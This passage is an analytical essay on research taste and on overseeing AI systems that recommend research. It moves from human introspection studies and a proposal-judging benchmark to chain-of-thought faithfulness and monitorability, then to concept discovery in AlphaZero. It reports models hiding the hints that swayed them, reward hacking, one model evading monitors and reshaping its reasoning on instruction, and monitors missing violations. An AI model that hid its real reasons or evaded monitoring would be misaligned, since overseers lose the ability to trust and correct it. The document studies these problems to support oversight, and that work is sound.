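Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of judgment that people cannot fully put into words, which he called tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not list the features that distinguish it. On his account, a person relies on many details while attending to the whole they form, and may lose the whole by attending to the details. For example, a pianist who starts watching her own fingers is likely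 to stumble.

Polanyi thought that scientists need tacit knowledge to find good problems. He took up the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can search for an answer, since people who know it have no need to search and people who don't know it cannot tell what to search for. He argued that scientists escape the puzzle because they can sense that there is something to find before they can say what it is. If he was right, requiring scientists to state all their reasons before starting would exclude some good directions. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he wrote that apprentices learn by watching a master and can pick up rules that the master does not know explicitly. Polanyi argued from examples, so his account does not show how much of research taste is tacit.

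Working researchers also find taste hard to teach. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, says taste is probably the hardest research skill to develop. As one exercise, he recommends listing ideas and having a mentor rate them. This teaches newcomers to predict an expert's verdicts, much as imitation training does. Researchers can explain part of their taste, though. They may first feel that a project is a rabbit hole, then use what they know of others' attempts to explain or overrule that feeling.

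### When people misreport their reasons

Tacit knowledge causes confusion mainly because people who can't explain a choice usually give a reason anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and that reason may be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked.

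In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Those who had seen that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as the reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

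People also credited influences that had no effect. When 152 students read an excerpt from a novel, including a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what causes what, which an outsider could apply just as well. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one.

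The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking study, objects that the study tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. That objection may successfully defend introspection, but it helps an overseer less, because a faithful explanation has to name the factors that produced the choice.

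*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 study in which people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

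In a follow-up, 80 people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each choice, and detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers found very few differences between 163 explanations of undetected swaps and 228 explanations of real choices, both when they counted types of words and when they used a statistical method that compares texts by meaning. If someone explains a choice by mentioning the smile of a face they actually rejected, that smile cannot be the reason for their choice. The explanations of real choices may still have been true, but nobody could tell that from their wording.

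Choosing between photographs after four seconds is a poor model of a decision that takes weeks and affects a career. Better questioning also seems to help people explain their choices. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) repeated the face experiment, but had a trained interviewer guide some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

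### When people report their reasons accurately

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies. Each option varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

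Participants' individual correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices, so they seem to have known something that the choices alone did not show. Their reports of shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute, were less precise. People who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not.

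These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues gave people a labeled list of attributes and asked about those, whereas the shoppers had to notice an influence that nobody had named. A researcher scoring proposals for novelty and feasibility is more like the people in the Morris study, and can probably say which of the two counted for more. But the same researcher may not realize they favored a proposal because it came last in the pile. A laboratory can check for that by changing the order of the proposals. This works for both human reviewers and AI systems, and doesn't rely on introspection.

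### Whether experts agree

People may share a skill that they can't explain. Native speakers, for example, agree on which sentences sound wrong even if they can't state the grammatical rules. If scientists agreed in the same way about which research is good, a laboratory could rely on their taste without hearing their reasons.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones, either in their scores or in the strengths and weaknesses they listed. They also differed in how many weaknesses led them to lower a score. But all the applications had eventually won funding, so the study left out weak ones, on which reviewers might have agreed.

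Two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covered the full range of submissions. In 2014 the organizers sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%), compared with about 35% if both had accepted the same share of papers at random. The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject, and more than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger repeat from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organizers had rerun the process.

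In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers from the first experiment. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. A laboratory that can fund ten of its 100 directions needs to spot good proposals at least as much as poor ones, because it still has to choose among those left after it rejects the obviously weak ones.

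### TASTE: asking researchers to agree on proposals

Those reviewers judged finished papers or long grant applications. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied shorter proposals for AI-safety research. Judging these is closer to choosing a laboratory's research directions. They wanted a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict experts' preferences, so they first had to find preferences that experts shared.

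Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that human researchers wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have led to it, and the researchers added some questions of their own. For each question, the model wrote 80 new proposals. Automatic grading cut these to 20, and an AI agent with some human guidance then chose three, looking for variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions. They acknowledge that selecting for resemblance made the proposals less novel, so the most unusual ones were probably cut before any expert saw them.

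Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then formed two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person could revise their scores.

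The researchers measured agreement by comparing each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence of the person whose preference was tested | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

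Before discussion, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it made strong confidence more informative. When people were still strongly confident after talking to a colleague, the other pair shared their preference 68% of the time, though this is based on only 65 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something beyond combining two opinions.

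The final benchmark uses only preferences with a gap of at least two points that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. For this estimate, they took one score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers, because often no single person outside the original pair had rated both. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can predict the firm opinions of two people, which their colleagues usually share.

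The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, and most of the others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Several also changed their estimates considerably, by as much as 25 percentage points, when the two proposals swapped places, much as position influenced the shoppers in the stocking study.

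### What filtering for agreement leaves out

Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, since a model shouldn't be marked wrong on a question that splits the experts. It also removes most of the difficult decisions, because it drops comparisons between proposals of similar quality and comparisons that researchers felt unsure about. Four people comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions make up to 540 comparisons, and only 19 of these passed the tests for confidence and score gap. (Most of the benchmark's pairs combine proposals written for different questions.)

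Filtering would probably drop the four directions that the laboratory's overseers could not understand. A score of 77% on TASTE would show that a model can stand in for experts when they are confident, but not that it chooses well when they hesitate, which is when a laboratory would most want advice. Even on 16 of the 92 pairs in the filtered set, most of the comparisons with the other pair of researchers went against the recorded preference, so a model could lose points there for sharing the majority's taste.

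Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The cause was one researcher misreading the proposal in 17% of them, one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work in 9%, confusing text in 6%, and uncertainty about how well the proposal answered its question in 5%. Colleagues can often settle disagreements like these by pointing to a sentence or a paper.

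Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. People can state such expectations even when they cannot say where they got them, and an experiment may show who was right. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. After they talked, she gave the two leading proposals equal scores, while he kept his ranking. They still disagreed, but a head of research listening would have known what the choice depended on.

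People could have these conversations without knowing what had caused their first impressions. When a researcher says "this technique won't generalize", others can examine that justification whether or not it produced the low score. Human explanations of taste are useful mainly because others can examine them, and the choice-blindness experiments do little to undermine that usefulness.

### When intuition deserves trust

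Experts who cannot explain their judgments may still be reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the impressive intuitions of firefighters and nurses, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues available at the time of the decision are related to what happens later. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick individual stocks or predict politics years ahead generally do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel confident in their intuitions whether or not the environment is regular.

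Researchers get quick feedback on some decisions and slow feedback on others. Someone debugging a training run may learn within hours whether a guess was right, and can make hundreds of such guesses in a year. A research direction may take years to succeed or fail. A scientist who commits to one new direction a year will see about 20 outcomes in 20 years, and will rarely learn how the rejected directions would have turned out. The outcomes are also noisy, since a good idea can fail because of a bug and a mediocre one can succeed because a well-funded group adopted it. A scientist's taste in experiments may therefore deserve more trust than their taste in directions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang found a weak link between experts' scores for proposals and for finished projects, which is what we would expect when feedback is this sparse and noisy.

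Outcome training can supply some of the practice that human scientists lack, because a model can learn from thousands of past results, far more than any person could try out. But training can't help where outcomes follow no regular pattern, and the cues a model learns may hold only within one field, as many did for Mule and colleagues' small model. An AI system developing intuition about ten-year research programs would also have the same shortage of clear outcomes to learn from as a human.

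### Whether asking more of AI is a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Applied to research, the argument would be that laboratories already back the choices of human scientists, who cannot fully explain their taste, so rejecting an AI system's choice only because nobody can explain it is a double standard.

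The argument works against overseers who demand a complete and faithful account of what produced each choice, because few human scientists could give one. AI systems may even share some of humans' limited ability to report on themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) presents evidence that language models can describe some of the processes behind their decisions, although their stated reasons are often unfaithful. But laboratories have other reasons to rely on human taste, and those reasons may not apply to an AI system.

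One advantage human scientists have is shared background. A head of research who hears a colleague call a project "the wrong scale" can fill in much of the argument, because they have read the same papers and seen similar projects fail. A system that learned from thousands of results may rely on a pattern that matches nothing in its overseers' experience. But reviewers with similar training often disagreed, so shared background helps people understand an objection more than it helps them reach the same verdict. It also gives them the same blind spots. Language models share some of this background because they learned from human writing.

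Human errors are also familiar. Funders know that scientists overrate their own methods and favor their friends, so they have rules about conflicts of interest. They also know that reviewers are biased against novel work, though they have had less success in correcting this. An AI researcher's mistakes may be stranger, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, but an AI system is much easier to test. Wen and colleagues ran hundreds of checks on their predictor, and no senior scientist would agree to that many. Overseers could come to know a system's errors quite well if they keep testing it and the developer does not replace it every few months.

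I would put more weight on a colleague's ability to answer questions.

A scientist who defends a direction has to respond when someone points out a misreading or an earlier failure, and may change their mind. More than a third of the disagreements in the TASTE discussions had causes like these. A predictor that outputs only the winner's name cannot respond to objections, while a chatbot can, but its answers help only if the objections can change its choice. Human answers are also imperfect, since people in the face experiments fluently defended choices they had never made. Overseers should therefore ask both humans and AI systems for claims they can check, and give little credit for fluency.

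The last difference is scale. A scientist with poor taste misdirects one group, and a direction that one laboratory rejects may find support at another. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of backing a good but unusual direction. The chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five follow the same AI system, which has a 30% chance of recommending the direction, the chance is only 30%. Human scientists share teachers and fashions, so their judgments are not fully independent, but the NeurIPS committees disagreed often enough to give many rejected papers a real second chance.

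## Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real reasons

An AI system can write a good argument for a research direction that it chose for some other reason. Suppose the laboratory's system recommends a project to remove near-duplicate documents from training data. It writes that duplicates waste computing time and make models more likely to memorize text, so removing them should give a better model for the same amount of computing. The overseers check the argument and agree with it. But the system learned from an archive in which projects that reported results on one benchmark usually did well. It picked this proposal because the proposal names that benchmark, and it would have done so even if the argument had been weaker.

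The explanation is plausible because the overseers find it convincing, and correct because its claims are true and support the project. But it is unfaithful because it leaves out the factor that produced the choice. If the laboratory had already removed its duplicates, the explanation would be incorrect, but an overseer who had forgotten this would still find it plausible. If the system had written that it chose the proposal because of its benchmark, the explanation would have been faithful, but it would have given a poor reason to use the compute.

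The overseers can judge this project on its merits and fund it, whatever led the system to recommend it. Their mistake is to use the system's explanation to predict its other choices. They may conclude that the system is good at spotting wasted compute and trust it with proposals they have no time to read. It may then recommend poor projects that name the favored benchmark and pass over good ones that don't. People misreport their reasons too, as the shoppers in the stocking study did, but one AI system can apply the same hidden preference to thousands of proposals.

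### How rewards shape written reasons

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An outcome reward depends only on how the answer turns out, not on this text. Suppose the system writes eight different explanations, recommends the duplicates project after each one, and the project succeeds. All eight get the same reward, including any that mention the benchmark, so training does not favor the ones that give its real reasons. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judge with this kind of reward.

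*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains that training still shapes the written reasoning indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. If a model needs the text to work out which proposal is better, bad reasoning will lead to more wrong answers, so training favors text that is useful to the model. People may not be able to read that text, and it may not mention every influence on the model's choice. The pressure disappears if the model can choose just as well without writing anything, which may be why the written reasoning in one of Mule and colleagues' models vanished partway through training.

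Researchers disagree about the overall effect of outcome training on stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding models only for verifiably correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that such training makes reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. Both could be partly right, since stated reasoning can help a monitor without being faithful.

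Developers could instead reward explanations that reviewers find convincing. Reviewers see the text but not the computation behind the choice, so they cannot reward faithfulness. The argument about duplicates might get 8 points out of 10, and an honest statement about the benchmark might get 3. Training on those scores would make the first kind of explanation more common without changing the system's preference for the benchmark. Overseers would then lose their easiest way to discover that preference.

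Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding reasoning for its style or content may make it less faithful. This can happen even when developers reward only how the final answer looks, because largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. But they think supervising the reasoning might also lead models to reason more safely, and they leave the tradeoff unresolved.

### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

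Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by experiment, because nobody can yet check it just by reading the network's weights. They change one factor in the input and see whether the model's choice changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts for their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. These biases, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

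Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to newer models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, using six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity alone does not explain why the models left out the hint.

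In another part of the Anthropic study, which is closer to the laboratory's problem, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models used the hints more as training went on but, by Young's account, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, adds that the models often wrote false justifications for their answers. A system that learned from its outcome reward to favor one benchmark might do the same.

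Young repeated the hint experiment in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young left one hint out of the main analysis because it only reordered the options. With the other five, models changed their answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning in these cases had depended on the hint and acknowledged it. By that judge's count, the share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. Young also used a more lenient method, accepting any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sending the rest to three other language models.

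| Source of the hinted answer | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, key phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
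| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but the Claude judge counted only about half of these texts as admitting that the opinion had mattered. A model might write that a professor favors C, then present its own derivation of C as if that had settled the question. People overseeing research choices should expect the same difficulty, because models were least likely to admit the influence of hints that resemble what a laboratory would encounter every week: the system's previous recommendation and a famous scientist's opinion.

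The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that swayed it, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. In another experiment he describes, which used logic puzzles, the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So overseers can learn little from a single "faithfulness rate" unless the test resembles the decisions they care about.

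People should also ask to see the AI's reasoning, not only the explanation that comes with its answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Checking whether a model's explanation mentions a hint can make the model seem less faithful than it is. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in a paper at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, showed that a hint can shape a model's reasoning steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures.

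*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help predict its answers. One model explains its answer, and a second model tries to predict the first model's answers on similar inputs, with and without that explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the second model's mistakes. The laboratory's overseers similarly want to know what the system will recommend next. But about two thirds of the mistakes remained, so overseers who read the explanations could still miss a hidden preference for one benchmark.

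### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues cited the studies by Turpin's and Yanda Chen's groups but still recommended that developers monitor models' written reasoning. A monitor, usually another AI model, can catch misbehavior without a complete account of how the monitored model reached its decision. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can do this, and it is a less strict standard than faithfulness.

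They give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. First, a Transformer passes each new word through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the text the model has written. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to use the text as working memory. People can usually read this text because the model learned to write from human language. Second, models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

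The first reason may not apply to research taste. Wen and colleagues' best predictor chose between research ideas without writing any reasoning, as did Mule and colleagues', so such choices do not seem to need a long written chain of reasoning, though planning a whole research agenda may well require more steps. An overseer who reads a system's reasons for preferring one proposal is therefore relying mostly on the system's habit of writing down its reasoning. The text can still reveal a bad reason. If the system writes that a project's benchmark will be easy to inflate, overseers should take that seriously, but they learn much less when the text contains nothing suspicious.

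OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for the company's new flagship model compared with earlier models. In these tests, Astra performs a task, and a monitor model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. A monitor given only the written reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed.

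The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In a test on health questions, deliberately changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. The duplicates project has the same problem. Astra's final answers in the health test cited the change more often than its predecessor's did, which is the reverse of the pattern Young found. It would therefore help overseers to read both the reasoning and the final answers.

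OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers instructed it to. The company released the model anyway because, in its other tests, Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor did.

Astra can also change its written reasoning when instructed to. In March, OpenAI published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, Astra could follow instructions about the style or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was of medium length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the model before that. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its written reasoning did not show how it got the answer.

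OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, yet this control increased during reinforcement learning. Avoiding rewards for convincing reasons is therefore probably not enough to keep written reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI's follow-up study in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control over the reasoning. It also found that better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without writing anything down. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

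Architecture matters because Korbak and colleagues' first argument assumes a standard Transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run the same layers several times and so do more computation between written words. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

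A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads an AI's reasoning. Exame describes a simulated security test in which AISI used a newer OpenAI model to look for violations by Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only Astra's actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained why the monitor did worse. A plausible rationale may have made violations look reasonable. In most of OpenAI's own tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. A laboratory that asks one AI system to review another's research recommendations should therefore test the reviewer both with and without the written reasons.

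### A faithfulness test for research choices

A search found no studies that test the faithfulness of explanations on research proposals. Wen and colleagues checked their predictor for hundreds of possible shortcuts, which is the first half of such a test, but the predictor wrote no reasons to compare with the results.

A laboratory could run the whole test itself, using 200 pairs of proposals, A and B, each with an expected gain on a benchmark. The system sees every pair twice, in separate sessions, and each time chooses one proposal and explains why. Suppose B's expected gain is always 4 points, while A's is 2 points in the first session and 6 in the second, with nothing else changed. A preference flips if the system picks B the first time and A the second. The laboratory then reads the explanations for each flip and counts how many give the expected gain as a reason.

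Suppose 60 of the 200 preferences flip, and the explanations cite the gain in 15 of those 60. The system then acknowledged the gain in 25% of the choices that the gain appeared to decide. With only 60 flips, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 37%.

Some of the 60 preferences may have flipped for reasons unrelated to the points A promised. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that produces the expected outcome after a change might have produced it anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that even removing a comma can alter a model's answer, and warns against relying on single runs. The laboratory should therefore repeat the sessions and include a control in which A still promises 2 points but an irrelevant number changes, such as the planned length of the final report.

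If 20 preferences move from B to A after the irrelevant edit, the change in expected gain probably accounts for only about 40 of the 60 flips. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a correction that works here too:

corrected rate = share of flips explained / share of flips caused by the gain = (15/60) / (40/60) = 37.5%

This favors the system, because it assumes that all 15 explanations were for flips that the gain caused. Even on that assumption, more than half of those flips went unexplained.

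The laboratory should also count how often explanations cite the gain when the preference does not flip. A system that cited it every time would score 100% on the flips, but overseers could not use its explanations to identify which choices depended on the gain. Suppose the explanations cite the gain in 35 of the 140 pairs that did not flip. That is 25%, the same rate as in the pairs that flipped, so a citation would not help predict a flip. If they cite it in only 7 of the 140, then 15 of the 22 pairs with a citation flipped (68%), compared with 45 of the 178 without one (25%). These explanations would still be unfaithful for most of the flips, but a citation would be useful evidence that a choice depended on the gain.

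| Flips beyond the control | Explanations that cite the gain | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Most of the flips, few other pairs | The system discloses this influence |
| Many | Few of the flips | The gain moves choices without appearing in the reasons |
| Few | Many | The gain is a stock phrase, or matters only when the difference is larger |
| Few | Few | Other factors decide most of these choices |

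Expected gain is a sensible thing to consider, so a large number of flips is not a fault in itself. The test measures only whether the system's stated reasons include expected gain when it affects the choice.

In the nearest published experiment, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small language models answered questions by choosing among short profiles, mostly of films and people. Each model also had to name something that a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to that profile, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The stated reason therefore had some effect on the choice, although the irrelevant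 sentence sometimes changed it too.

The effect did not reappear clearly with three other models. Even the irrelevant sentence shifted choices more when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticized than to one it had not mentioned. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. An early version of his software also misread 17% of the answers that could be checked, recording the option the model had rejected. A laboratory should read a good sample of the explanations by hand before it trusts its own counts.

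### Factors that nobody thought to vary

A system can get a perfect score on this test without disclosing the main factor in its choices. Suppose it strongly prefers any proposal that names its favored benchmark, and compares expected gains only when both proposals name it or neither does. The benchmark then decides 140 of the pairs, regardless of A's expected gain. In the other 60, the choice flips between sessions, and the explanation cites the expected gain every time. The corrected result would be 100%, although the system never disclosed the factor that decided 70% of its choices. The test misses that factor because the benchmark's name was the same in both sessions and so could not cause a flip.

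Varying more factors helps. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a method that estimates which concepts in a question most affect a model's answers, then compares them with the concepts the model's explanations mention. A laboratory could test its proposals the same way by changing the benchmark, the proposed method, the cost and the authors' names one at a time. A person or model still has to list the concepts, and even the hundreds of shortcuts that Wen and colleagues tested left others possible.

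The overseers could also delete one sentence at a time from each proposal and record which deletions change the choice. With 30 sentences per proposal, the 200 pairs would need 12,000 sessions, a manageable amount of reading for a language model. If removing the sentence that names the benchmark repeatedly reversed the choice, the overseers would have found that factor without having to suspect it beforehand. They would still miss preferences that depend on the whole text, such as a liking for a certain writing style or for proposals that resemble past winners. To find those, researchers may have to look for concepts inside the network.

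## Learning concepts from superhuman game-playing networks

People's longest experience of trying to understand outcome-trained AI comes from board games. Programs that learned to judge positions from the results of games now play far better than any human, and the best players have spent ten years trying to work out what the programs have learned. Overseers who want to learn from an AI that does research, and not just obey or ignore it, can look at how well those players have done.

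AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its outcome reward is the result of the game. Its neural network estimates which side is winning and which moves look promising, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead.

This kind of training can produce familiar ideas before it produces new ones. In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls the 40-day training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that also learned from self-play. It rediscovered the standard corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries. Later in training, it replaced some of them with variations nobody knew, which professionals now study. The conventional ideas that Si and colleagues' model settled on may therefore be a poor guide to what much longer training would produce.

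### From a search tree to a concept

AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that chess players would recognize, even though it was trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers could predict many human concepts from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. The network may therefore also contain concepts that people lack but could learn.

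Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. A position's score for that concept is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by its weight.

To find a direction, they used AlphaZero's own search. From a given position, the search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered and rejected. Both lines start from the same board, so they have a lot in common, and the differences between them may show what made one better. Writing z⁺ for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, the problem is to

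minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step compared.

The quantity to minimize is called the L1 norm. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. (The two scores also have to differ by some fixed margin, since otherwise the weights could shrink towards zero without end.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations. Activations on the chosen line exceed those on the rejected line by (2, 0, 3) at the first step and (2, 1, 0) at the second, and the concept score must be at least 1 higher on the chosen line at both steps. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) satisfy both conditions with a norm of 0.5. The weights (0, 1, 0.33) also do, with a norm of 1.33. The method would pick the first solution, which uses a single activation.

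A real layer has thousands of activations and a line of play has only a few steps, so some direction will nearly always separate the two lines, even if it doesn't represent a meaningful concept. Schut and colleagues therefore put every candidate direction through two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions that scored especially high for it and trained a weaker "student" network to copy AlphaZero's moves on some of them. If the concept was real and useful, the student should then agree with AlphaZero more often on other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

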